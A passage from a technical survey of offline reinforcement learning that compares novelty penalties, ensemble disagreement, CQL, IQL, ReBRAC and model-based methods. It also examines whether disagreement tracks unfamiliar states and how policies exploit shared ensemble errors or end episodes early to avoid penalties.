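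Rezaeifar and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder instead. This network compresses an action, given the state, into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was mostly higher for altered actions and grew with the amount of noise. Using this error as a penalty gave an average score of 50.3 on 12 locomotion datasets, against 52.3 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), and 42.6 on 12 datasets for a simulated hand, against 40.3 for CQL. They used one pair of penalty weights for all the locomotion tasks and one for all the hand tasks, which is a stricter test than choosing a weight for each dataset.

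### How RND recovered

Two years later, Nikulin and colleagues repeated the comparison of recorded and altered actions and got the opposite result. RND separated them about as well as a trained ensemble of 25 Q-networks. The results probably differ because the predictor in Rezaeifar and colleagues' published code had two fewer layers than the target, so it may have been unable to copy the target even on the training data. Nikulin and colleagues could not confirm this, because the earlier paper does not list its final RND settings.

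Even so, agents trained with a plain RND penalty scored below CQL. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that training could not move the policy back toward actions with a low penalty. To test this, they removed the Q-networks and trained the policy only to reduce the penalty while keeping some randomness in its actions. Since recorded actions have the lowest penalty, the policy should have learned to imitate them. With most designs of the target network, the penalty stayed far too high, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones.

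The exception was a design called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). The usual design joins the state and action into one input. With FiLM, the action passes through the network and the state rescales and shifts its hidden features:

new feature = scale(s) · feature + shift(s)

In a toy problem with four states and two-dimensional actions, the slope of the usual penalty was erratic except very close to the recorded actions. With FiLM, the slope pointed towards the recorded actions from everywhere. A penalty can therefore be correctly high on every unfamiliar action and still fail, because a policy that learns by following the slope also needs it to lead back to the recorded actions.

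The resulting algorithm, SAC-RND, trains the predictor once and then freezes it, so the penalty for a given action doesn't change during training as Q-disagreement does. It averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, the same as EDAC, the ensemble method with a diversity term. On the antmaze tasks it averaged 76.6, compared with 83.6 for MSG and 50.6 for CQL. A million updates took 20 minutes, about as long as an ensemble of ten took.

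Later tests were less favourable. The same four researchers reran SAC-RND with ten new random seeds in place of four in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023). The locomotion average was 82.6, and the antmaze average fell to 60.9 on a newer version of the datasets. On the simulated hand, SAC-RND averaged 12.9 even after tuning, well below the 36.7 that an agent gets by imitating the data.

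RND still requires the designer to choose a penalty weight. The best weights for the locomotion datasets ranged from 0.1 to 25, and Nikulin and colleagues estimate that the designer would need to try at least five policies in the real environment to get satisfactory results.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, argue that RND allocates its bonuses inconsistently. They train a predictor to copy a distribution of random networks, which also yields an approximate visit count, and report that the method also works as a penalty on D4RL. This design uses many networks again, although the random ones need no training.

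### CQL: lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Rezaeifar and colleagues also connect novelty penalties to methods that keep the policy near the recorded behaviour. They build a reference policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−b(s, a)/τ), where b is the novelty penalty, so familiar actions are likely. They then penalise the agent's policy for diverging from this reference. As τ approaches zero, this becomes the same as subtracting b. A designer who only wants to stay near the data may be able to do so without measuring novelty.

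CQL does so by changing the values. *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes its loss in a form equivalent to

loss = Bellman error + α · average over recorded s of [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions in s]

The log of the summed exponentials behaves like a smooth maximum, so minimising the loss lowers the highest values in each state and raises those of recorded actions. If three actions have values of 5, 5 and 8, and the data contain only the first, the added term pushes the third down with a strength of 0.91 and the second with only 0.05, while it pushes the first up by 0.95. It therefore pushes an unrecorded action down strongly only if the action's value is high enough that the policy might choose it. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) uses a simpler version that replaces the smooth maximum with the average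 value of sampled actions. With uniform sampling, this version pushes all actions down equally.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that this kind of loss can make the learned values a lower bound on a policy's true value, so the policy is improved using a cautious estimate. This bound can be much too low, and Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the pessimism with targets that span several steps of a recorded trajectory. They report consistently higher D4RL scores than single-step methods.

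### IQL: never querying an unrecorded action

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the question of what an unrecorded action is worth. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), the algorithm never looks up the value of an action outside the dataset during training. It learns a separate state value V(s) from recorded actions, by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

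Here 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise, and τ lies between 0.5 and 1. The loss therefore weights actions that are better than V by τ and the rest by 1 − τ. If two recorded actions have values of 0 and 10 and occur equally often, V settles at 5 when τ is 0.5, at 9 when it is 0.9 and at 9.9 when it is 0.99. IQL then trains the Q-network toward r + γV(s′), which doesn't require the policy to generate an action.

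The policy learns by imitating recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q − V)). *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes β as controlling the balance between copying the recorded policy and choosing the action with the highest value. The 2021 paper reports a million updates in under 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Researchers still use the method, and *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) applies it to a robot that moves around and handles objects.

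IQL is simple, but its performance depends on its settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found five alternative implementation choices, including a high τ and no reward scaling, that each cut IQL's total return by 14% to 17%.

### ReBRAC against EDAC

Tarasov and colleagues' own method, ReBRAC, extends the imitation-based TD3+BC. It has two Q-networks and measures the policy's departure from the data as a squared distance. The policy maximises

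Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ · (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. The Bellman target has its own penalty:

y = r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − β₂ · (a′ − â′)²]

where a′ is the policy's next action and â′ is the recorded one. The formulas resemble those for a disagreement penalty, with distance in place of the standard deviation.

Tarasov and colleagues compared the results with published scores for EDAC. In the table, ReBRAC's antmaze score is the average of its four scores on those mazes.

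| Tasks | EDAC | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 18 datasets | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| Antmaze, medium and large, 4 datasets | 0 | 68.8 |
| Simulated hand, 12 datasets | 21.9 | 58.6 |
| Simulated hand without expert data, 8 datasets | 17.4 | 25.5 |

EDAC is somewhat better at locomotion and far worse elsewhere. Its results on the expert data for the hand are the strongest evidence against ensembles. On hammering, opening a door and moving a ball, EDAC scored between −0.3 and 0.2, while imitation scored between 35 and 126 and ReBRAC above 100. An agent could have done well by copying the data, but penalising disagreement did not keep EDAC close enough to it. Other ensembles do better in mazes. MSG scored 80.5 across all six, against 76.8 for ReBRAC, but each run took about five hours, compared with 24 minutes for ReBRAC.

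But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. ReBRAC also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the Q-networks, and a discount factor of 0.999 in the mazes, while EDAC used neither. Without layer normalisation, ReBRAC's overall average fell from 72.2 to 38.0, and its antmaze average fell from 75.3 to zero. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, the antmaze average was 21.0. Some of ReBRAC's lead over EDAC may therefore come from choices that could also be used with an ensemble, and Tarasov and colleagues say these choices still need to be tested in other methods.

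In ReBRAC, nearly all the benefit comes from restraining the policy. In tests, removing the policy's penalty reduced the overall average to 11.4, while removing the penalty from the target left it at 71.5.

### What staying close gives up

An and colleagues object that an agent should be free to take new actions with predictable values, and this objection applies to these methods in different ways. In the van example, CQL would lower the estimated value of driving at the unrecorded speed of 40 if that speed began to look attractive, and IQL would never estimate that value. An RND penalty would depend on how new the speed was, not on how well the trips at 30 and 50 determined its value.

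ReBRAC behaves differently, and sometimes worse. With equally many trips at each speed, the average squared distance, and so the penalty, is lowest at exactly 40, the speed nobody has driven. That is harmless here, but if half the drivers in the data steer a metre to the left of a rock and the other half steer a metre to the right, the penalty is lowest for steering straight at the rock.

The locomotion scores partly support An and colleagues. EDAC's advantage is largest where the data contain much poor or mixed behaviour. On data recorded while an agent was still learning, EDAC scored 61.3 against ReBRAC's 51.0 on HalfCheetah and 87.1 against 77.3 on Walker2d. On random hopping data, EDAC scored 25.3 and ReBRAC 8.1. But on the medium hopping data, ReBRAC scored 102.0 and EDAC 101.6, both nearly twice the score from imitation. A weak pull towards the data allows large improvements, so the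 objection depends heavily on β₁. Tarasov and colleagues chose values from 0.001 to 0.1 for the locomotion datasets and estimate that ReBRAC needs about ten trial policies to reach its best results.

### Offline learning with no penalty at all

All the methods described so far penalise actions for unfamiliarity. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether an offline agent needs to do this. They train an ensemble of models that predict rewards and next states, treat each model as one way the world might be, and look for the policy with the highest average return across them. A pessimistic method would instead optimise for the worst model, or something close to it. The policy also uses the history of the current episode to infer which model fits and adjust its actions.

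Ni and colleagues illustrate the idea with a slot machine that has two arms and allows 100 pulls. The recorded arm pays out half the time, and the data contain no pulls of the other. The models disagree about ten times as much over the unrecorded arm, so an agent with a large enough disagreement penalty never pulls it. An agent without the penalty tries it briefly, then keeps to whichever arm seems better. If ten pulls are enough to decide, this agent gets about 3 fewer payouts than the penalised one when the unrecorded arm pays out 20% of the time, and about 30 more when it pays out 80% of the time.

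Dropping the penalty brings back the overestimation that it was there to control. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, counters this with long simulations. After H simulated steps, the target is

predicted rewards for H steps, discounted + γᴴ · estimated value of what follows

With γ at 0.99, the estimated value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. An inflated estimate therefore does little harm after a long simulation, but errors in the simulation have more time to build up. To limit these errors, NEUBAY stops a simulation when its models disagree by more than a threshold taken from the recorded data. Unlike MOReL's cut-off, stopping does not reduce the agent's reward, because the target still includes the estimated value of continuing. NEUBAY often simulates between 64 and 512 steps, and versions limited to short simulations failed because their value estimates were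 far too high.

On 33 datasets from D4RL and a second benchmark, NeoRL, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set a new best score on seven. It did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of behaviour. An agent has the most to gain from unrecorded actions when the data are poor. If the data already contain good behaviour, trying alternatives mostly lowers reward. In the slot-machine example, the pessimistic agent did slightly better whenever the unrecorded arm was the worse one.

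Pessimism is more useful when a single trial can be disastrous. Suppose an untried action has a 1% chance of breaking a robot and losing 1,000 points, and otherwise gains 30 points. Its average return is about 20 points, so an agent that maximises the average will try it, whereas one that prepares for the worst case will avoid it.

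## Does disagreement rise in states the agent has not seen?

A disagreement penalty can keep an agent out of unfamiliar states only if the ensemble's members disagree more there than in familiar ones. The best-known measurements, by An et al. and Bai et al., don't settle this because they cover unfamiliar actions only in states from the dataset. A few other experiments have tested unfamiliar states directly, with mixed results.

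### What a test has to compare

Testing whether disagreement rises in unseen states requires a measure of novelty that does not come from the ensemble. In a small grid, a researcher can count visits to each state. In a continuous space, she can measure the distance from a state to the nearest recorded one. She can also train the agent in one environment and collect test states from another that differs in a known way, but this counts every state in the second environment as new, and some may be familiar.

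A researcher can also compare disagreement with the error in the estimated values. In a simulator, she can reset the environment to a chosen state, run the policy from there many times and average the returns. The value error is the gap between this average and the ensemble's mean estimate. Jin and colleagues' guarantee for pessimism depends on this error, not on novelty.

Disagreement can be a good measure of error even when it is a poor measure of novelty. For example, if the Q-networks agree about a repainted corridor and are right, their low disagreement correctly indicates low error, but it doesn't show that the corridor looks new.

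Studies usually compare disagreement with novelty using a rank correlation or a detection rate. A rank correlation is 1 if the states fall in the same order by disagreement as by novelty, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It ignores the shape of the curve, which is useful because theories predict different shapes. In the linear analysis, the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√(N + 1) after N visits, while in other work uncertainty is inversely proportional to the density of the data. For detection, a common score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar state has more disagreement than a random familiar one, or 50% for guessing.

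### Toy data with a known gap

The simplest test uses data whose gaps are visible. Smit (2021), in *Know what it does not know*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, fitted curves to two clusters of points with a gap between them. The left cluster had no noise and the right one had plenty. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be low in both clusters, about equal in the two, and high in the gap and beyond the edges. Smit tried three methods:

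- Dropout switches off random neurons at every prediction and measures how much repeated predictions vary.
- The ensemble had several output heads, each with a fixed random prior and its own resample of the data.
- Orthonormal certificates are extra linear outputs that learn to give zero on the training data, under a constraint that keeps them different from one another. An output far from zero marks a new input.

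Dropout's uncertainty rose in the gap only at a fairly high dropout rate. Its predictions also remained uncertain inside the clusters, more so in the noisy one, so its uncertainty did not separate noise from lack of data. The ensemble's disagreement was almost zero in both clusters and much higher elsewhere. The certificates showed the same pattern, but on a scale unrelated to the predictions. Smit had to multiply them by 10 or 75 to make them visible on the plot, and a designer would also have to rescale them before subtracting them from a value.

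This result clearly favours ensembles with priors, but Smit judged it from plots, the inputs were one-dimensional, and the targets were fixed, unlike those of Q-networks. In a later experiment with an offline agent, Smit plotted the disagreement penalty over a map of the recorded positions in a maze. The agent observed only its position and velocity, yet he reports that the walls could be located from its uncertainty. The plot illustrates disagreement in unfamiliar states but does not measure a correlation.

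### Two tests in changed environments

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) tested whether disagreement about Q-values reveals that the environment has changed. Their network had ten heads on shared hidden layers. One task was a grid with two rooms, where the agent started on the left and the goal was on the right. Each further version of the grid moved the range of starting positions one column right and the range of goals one column left. In the other task, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a pad, whose position shifted across versions from the upper left toward the lower right.

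The detector flagged a sample as unfamiliar if the variance across the heads was more than one standard deviation above its average in training. Sedlmeier and colleagues scored the detector by F1, the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of flagged samples that came from the changed environment, and the share of samples from the changed environment that the detector flagged.

In the grid, the ensembles scored between 0.674 for the smallest change and 0.958 for a large one. On the landing task, an ensemble with a fixed random prior achieved the best score, 0.903, for the largest change. Detectors based on dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the grid and between 0.280 and 0.484 on the landing task. Their scores had no clear relation to the size of the change.

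The lower ensemble F1 scores mean very little, because a detector that flags every sample scores 0.667 if half the samples come from each environment. With the smallest change, four of the five goal columns also occurred in training, so many samples labelled unfamiliar were probably familiar. The high scores also need some caution, because F1 depends on the mix of samples. An agent that gets lost in the changed environment produces longer episodes, which add more samples from that environment. If 90% of the samples come from there, flagging everything scores 0.95.

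Two other observations by Sedlmeier and colleagues do not have this problem. The gap between average disagreement in the original grid and in the most altered one widened during training. Across the altered versions, the agent's return was lower where disagreement was higher. This is good evidence that disagreement can rise in unfamiliar states. But both tasks moved the goal, which changes the value of nearly every action, so one would expect disagreement about values to detect these changes well.

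In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) replaced the state with random noise at every step of three simulated control tasks, including pole balancing and spacecraft landing. Ensembles of Q-networks detected the noise poorly, as did dropout. Two other methods, which both come close to measuring novelty directly, detected it very well. One, deep kernel learning, applies a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, to features that a network has learned. The other, an evidential network, estimates how densely the training data cover those features.

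In the same experiments, the ensemble's disagreement about the training environment did not settle at a low level as training continued. Only the evidential network became more certain with more data. The ensemble's continued disagreement could by itself prevent detection, because high disagreement doesn't distinguish new states if it is also high in familiar ones.

The results may conflict because the test states differed. A landing pad in a new place is a coherent situation with a different value, while pure noise corresponds to no situation. The ensembles differed too, as Charpentier and colleagues trained separate networks that also predicted the noise in the returns, while Sedlmeier and colleagues used heads that shared their hidden layers, and some versions had priors or trained on different subsets of the data. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time on the other's test,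 so the cause remains unknown.

### Disagreement about values and about next states

Even in a familiar environment, Q-disagreement may be a poor guide to where an agent lacks data. *Query the Agent* (Alverio, Katz and Barbu, 2022) studied an agent that learns to reach goals in mazes and sets its own practice goals where it is most uncertain. The agent has three Q-networks, each with an extra output layer that predicts the next state from the same internal features. Its uncertainty is the standard deviation among these three predictions. When the standard deviation among the Q-values was used instead, the agent learned much more slowly, over 12 random seeds.

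Their explanation is that a Q-value combines errors from the reward, the next state and the estimated value of that state, while a next-state prediction has only one source of error. In these mazes every reward is −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the value estimates were probably the main source of error.

The set-up also put Q-disagreement at a disadvantage. All three Q-networks trained toward one shared target, the lower of two randomly chosen networks' estimates. In well-covered states, this removes disagreement about later steps, and the remaining disagreement may arise mostly because the networks haven't finished fitting the target.

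The way the agent picks goals makes the result harder to interpret. It rescales the uncertainties from 0 to 1, and with Alverio and colleagues' settings it can only choose goals that score above about 0.94. A little noise can therefore change which goals qualify, and adding a little random noise to the next-state signal made learning collapse. The experiment shows that next-state disagreement was the better signal for picking goals, but not how closely either signal followed visit counts or value errors.

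*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied ensembles of dynamics models, the kind used by MOPO and MOReL. It compared several uncertainty measures with the true prediction error during simulated runs of a hopping robot, and the ordinary ensemble variance followed the error most closely. The measures correlated better with the models' error than with distance from the training distribution, and successful penalties could be low for data far from the dataset.

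For a dynamics model, that is arguably the right behaviour, since a robot in free fall follows simple physics whether or not the dataset contains the fall. But it also means that a good penalty does not necessarily detect novelty. The result also does not automatically carry over to Q-networks, because their training targets depend partly on their own predictions.

### Why members agree in new states

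The members of an ensemble usually share an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure, so they can extrapolate in the same way. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case, in which members start with identical weights and never disagree, however wrong they are. Members with different starting weights can also disagree very little when they are wrong, if the architecture and the learning rule make them all learn in nearly the same way. This is why the wheeled robot's ensemble agreed about speeds it had not seen.

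Members can also agree because they all ignore the new feature of the state, as with the repainted corridor. The training data does not always show whether the feature matters. Suppose a warehouse robot has only seen dry, matt floors. Nothing in its data links shininess to value, so the networks may all treat a wet, shiny floor as an ordinary one. Their agreement then looks the same as their agreement about the repainted corridor.

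### Why members disagree in familiar states

Q-networks can disagree about a familiar state if it leads to an unfamiliar one. In a simulator without randomness, one visit to a state-action pair reveals the reward and the next state. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that any remaining disagreement in a well-trained ensemble must then come from the value of the next state. In its experiments, penalising disagreement about the current state-action pair, the next pair or both gave similar performance and similar uncertainty. A visit count would miss doubt about what follows a familiar state, but a penalty meant to keep the agent away from unfamiliar states should include it.

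The other causes are less useful. One is noise in the returns. Suppose that each update moves a member's estimate 1% of the way toward a target with random noise of standard deviation 10, and that the members draw their own batches of data. The estimates never settle. In the long run, each one fluctuates around the true average with a standard deviation of

10 · √(0.01/1.99) ≈ 0.71

A dataset with 10,000 such returns determines the average to within about 0.1, so the disagreement is about seven times as large as the real uncertainty. Lowering the learning rate reduces the disagreement, but more training does not. If all the members train on the same batches in the same order, they share much of the fluctuation, and the shared part does not appear as disagreement.

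Large rewards have a similar effect while training is incomplete. Suppose two members start from an estimate of zero, and one has moved 98% of the way to the target and the other 99%. Their estimates differ by 0.1 if the target is 10, but by 10 if the target is 1,000. A penalty would then discourage the agent from entering a well-recorded state because the state is valuable.

Moving targets keep the training incomplete. If a state's value rises by one point every thousand updates, two members that lag 500 and 1,500 updates behind will differ by a point, even though both have seen the state many times. This may be why disagreement did not settle in the experiments by Charpentier and colleagues. They cite theoretical work in which Osband and colleagues argue that an ensemble's uncertainty may fail to converge even on simple tasks.

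### Separating noise from lack of data

A designer can try to remove the effect of noisy returns by having each member predict a whole distribution of returns instead of an average. In quantile methods, a member outputs a list of values that divide the possible returns into equally likely parts. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues start from a formula by Clements and colleagues that splits the total variance of these numbers in two:

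total variance = average over quantiles of (variance across members) + variance over quantiles of (average across members)

The first term estimates epistemic uncertainty, because it is zero when all members predict the same distribution. The second estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of the distribution that the members predict on average. The table shows four ensembles, each with two members, three quantiles and an average return of 10.

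| Case | Member A | Member B | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known gamble | 0, 10, 20 | 0, 10, 20 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Certain payoff of unknown size | 5, 5, 5 | 15, 15, 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Doubt only about the spread | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 10, 20 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Shared mistake | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two cases, a penalty on the epistemic term works as intended, because it does not affect the gamble and discourages the payoff of unknown size. In the third case, both members estimate the same average, so ordinary Q-disagreement would be zero, but the epistemic term is 16.7 because they differ about the risk. A designer who cares only about average returns would not want to penalise that difference.

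The last case is the most serious. If the true return is always 2, both members are wrong by 8, yet the formula gives zero uncertainty. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add another term, the squared distance between the ensemble's average and the Bellman target. With a target of 2, this term adds 64.

The extra term requires a target, which is calculated from a recorded reward and next state. A state the agent has never visited has neither, so the term can't reveal a shared mistake there. It is still useful for its intended purpose, which is choosing the recorded transitions an agent should train on again. Chance rewards can also inflate the term. If the well-known gamble happens to pay 20, the squared distance is 100, although there is nothing left to learn. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues counter this by dividing the enlarged epistemic term by the aleatoric one.

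They tested the ratio on a gambling task with five options that had the same average payoff but different amounts of noise. An agent that chose its training examples by how large the prediction error was kept returning to the noisiest options. Choosing by the ratio reduced the error in the estimated payoffs about as well as choosing by the true error, which no real agent could know. The split works in this simple setting, where every option has data.

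### What an infinite ensemble would measure

For very wide networks, theory gives an exact answer to what disagreement measures. The key quantity is the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′), which describes how strongly a training step on input x′ changes the output at input x. It acts as a measure of similarity between inputs. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, write the variance of an infinite ensemble at x as

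variance at x = K(x, x) − K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · K(X, x)

where X is the list of all training inputs. The formula holds for infinitely wide networks that start from suitable random functions and fit fixed targets exactly. With a single training input, and with K scaled so that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, it becomes 1 − k², where k is the similarity between x and that training input. The variance is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9, 0.75 at 0.5 and 1 for an input with nothing in common with the data.

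The training targets do not appear in the formula. In this idealised setting, neither the size of the rewards nor the noise in them affects disagreement, and disagreement measures only novelty, relative to the similarities built into the architecture. A repainted corridor counts as familiar if the kernel gives the images from before and after the repainting a similarity close to 1.

In the mismatches described above, large rewards or moving targets cause disagreement because the networks are finite and their training is unfinished. Members disagree about later steps because their Bellman targets are independent. If every member fits the same target exactly, the formula applies again, and disagreement measures only how new the current state and action are.

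It also narrows the gap between ensembles and random network distillation (RND). *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft, derives an equivalence between RND and deep ensembles in an idealised setting, consistent with the linear example. To the extent that real networks behave this way, a Q-ensemble with shared targets uses more computation to obtain what RND provides with two networks.

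### Estimating the variance with one network

Computing the formula directly requires inverting a table with one row and one column for every training input, which is impossible for large datasets. Zanger and colleagues obtain the same number by ordinary training. For a single input x, the procedure is:

1. Compute the similarity between x and every training input.
2. Train a network to output these similarities at the training inputs.
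3. Subtract the trained network's output at x from K(x, x).

If the only training input has a similarity of 0.9 to x, the network learns to output 0.9 at that input. Its output at x is 0.9 times as large, or 0.81, so the variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, as before.

Training a separate network for every state would be impractical, so contextual similarity distillation gives one network a second input that specifies which state x the similarities refer to. The network trains on pairs of inputs, usually both from the dataset. Entering a new state as both inputs gives the variance at that state.

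Zanger and colleagues tested this on four sets of small images, such as handwritten digits and clothing. They trained on one set and measured how well the uncertainty distinguished it from images in the other sets and from altered images in the same set.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 85.7% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 92.3% |
| Ensemble of 15 | 94.0% |
| RND | 94.4% |
| Contextual similarity distillation | 96.6% |
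| With altered copies of the training images | 98.2% |
| With unlabelled images from the test sets | 98.6% |

The single network detected new images better than an ensemble of 15, and RND did about as well as that ensemble. Both findings fit the theory. But the labels were fixed, so the findings are evidence about disagreement in ordinary prediction and only weak evidence about Q-networks.

The method also has to extrapolate, because the network never trained on the new state as its second input. Its estimate is therefore least reliable in the states where a penalty matters most. The gain from adding unlabelled test images suggests that extrapolating reduces accuracy somewhat. An offline agent has no unlabelled examples of states it has not visited, although it could use altered copies of its own data.

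Zanger and colleagues used the estimate as an exploration bonus in a three-dimensional maze with a reward only at the goal. Theirs was the only method that found the goal in every run of all three versions of the maze, and RND came closest. They list offline learning as future work. A later chapter of Zanger's dissertation presents a method for value functions, called universal value-function uncertainties, and separates uncertainty about value from "myopic" uncertainty, which is limited to the current step. A penalty based only on myopic uncertainty would not deter the agent from a familiar doorway that leads somewhere unknown.

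### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these tests compares Q-disagreement with both novelty and value error in the same set of unfamiliar states. A researcher could do this in a simulator by recording data in a maze with some regions left out, training the ensemble to evaluate one fixed policy, and then placing the agent in states at many distances from the data. She would run the policy repeatedly from each state to estimate that state's true value. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, 400 runs would give an average with a standard error of 0.5.

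The test states should include new features that affect the value, such as a moved goal, and others that do not, such as a different wall colour. Some familiar regions should have noisy rewards and some should have large ones. The same states could then be used to compare Q-disagreement with next-state disagreement and RND, under both shared and independent targets.

The deciding figure would be the rank correlation between disagreement and value error among states equally far from the data. If it is high, disagreement among Q-networks provides information that no measure of novelty can, and An and colleagues' case for penalising uncertainty instead of novelty is sound. If it is near zero, a designer could switch to RND and lose nothing. For safety, the researcher should also report how many states have greatly overestimated values on which the networks closely agree, because the guarantee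 for pessimism can fail if the policy can reach even one of them.

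## How a policy can escape or exploit the penalty

Tests of whether disagreement tracks novelty average over states that a researcher has picked, whereas training steers a policy towards the states and actions that score highest after the penalty. Disagreement can therefore be a good guide on average and still fail to restrain a policy, because the policy ends up choosing unfamiliar states and actions where disagreement is low.

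### Searching among errors that the members share

Suppose an agent can choose among K unfamiliar actions, each with a true value of 0. Member i estimates the value of action k as

Qᵢ(k) = cₖ + eᵢₖ

Every member makes the error cₖ, perhaps because they all extrapolate in the same way, while eᵢₖ is member i's own error. All these errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the ensemble is very large and λ is 2, the agent's choice follows in four steps:

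1. The members' own errors average out, so the ensemble's mean estimate for action k is cₖ.
2. The shared error moves every estimate by the same amount and adds nothing to the disagreement. The members' own errors give every action a disagreement of 1.
3. The penalised score of action k is therefore cₖ − 2.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest score, which is the largest of the K shared errors minus 2.

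The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54, and the largest of a thousand averages about 3.24. With a penalty of 2 subtracted, the best score averages about −0.46 with ten actions and 1.24 with a thousand, even though the true value of every action is 0.

| Unfamiliar actions | Best score from a single network | Best ensemble mean | Best ensemble mean minus the penalty | Chance that the best penalised score is above 0 |
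|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.54 | −0.46 | 21% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.51 | 0.51 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.24 | 1.24 | almost 100% |

A shared error exceeds 2 only about 2.3% of the time, so the penalty keeps the scores of nearly 98% of actions below their true values. But among a thousand actions, about 23 are still overestimated, and the agent picks the one with the largest overestimate.

Suppose the agent can also take a familiar action worth 1, on which the members agree. It chooses an unfamiliar action instead about 1% of the time when there are ten of them and about 74% of the time when there are a thousand, losing a point each time. Disagreement is 1 for every unfamiliar action and 0 for the familiar one, so it would pass a detection test perfectly, and the test can't reveal this kind of failure.

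Adding members to the ensemble doesn't remove the error they share, because averaging doesn't reduce it. With N members, the error of the ensemble's mean has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/N), which is 1.10 for five members and 1.001 for 500, and can't fall below 1.

A larger λ helps in this example. The largest error grows slowly with the number of actions and averages only about 4.9 for a million of them, so a λ of 5 would usually be enough even then. But the agent would also reject an unfamiliar action that really was four points better than the familiar one.

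Raising λ also works here only because the members disagree equally about every action. Suppose they agree almost exactly about 100 of the 1,000 actions, but their shared errors are as large as before. The best score among those 100 averages about 2.5 whatever λ is, and a higher λ only makes the agent more likely to choose one of them. The aligned gradients that An and colleagues found in SAC-N leave some actions almost unpenalised in the same way.

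Neighbouring actions have similar errors, so a million possible torques may give a policy far fewer than a million independent chances to find an error that the penalty misses. However, the policy gets more chances because it chooses an action at every step and training repeats the search after each update. Methods that keep the policy close to recorded actions limit this search, whereas adding ensemble members does not.

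An offline learning algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated return, and that estimate tends to be too high. Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler (2006), and *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to offline learning.

### Ending the episode to stop the deductions

When an algorithm subtracts the penalty from every reward, a policy can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early. Suppose a robot in unfamiliar territory can take ten more steps with a reward of 0.1 each, or crash at once for a reward of −1. Ignoring discounting, continuing is worth 1, which is better than crashing. A penalty of 0.3 per step lowers the value of continuing to −2 and the value of crashing to −1.3, so the robot learns to crash.

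Crashing becomes the more rewarding choice for the robot once the penalty exceeds 0.2 per step. This threshold falls as the task gets longer, and with a hundred steps left it would be 0.11.

A lower confidence bound on the whole route is less prone to this. Suppose that λ is 1 and the penalty of 0.3 reflects independent errors in the ten rewards. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 0.95, and the bound for continuing is 0.05, well above −1. With λ above about 2.1, however, the crash would still score higher. The Bellman target for a final step contains only the recorded reward, so members trained on many crashes give similar estimates of a crash's value.

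The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where an agent learns its reward function from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it termination bias, because an agent whose rewards are all negative tends to end the episode as soon as it can. Rewards that are always positive cause survival bias, where the agent tends to prolong the episode.

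*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a test with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one, so a good score on a single task can come from the bias alone. Measures of caution can mislead in the same way, because an agent that crashes early also visits few unfamiliar states.

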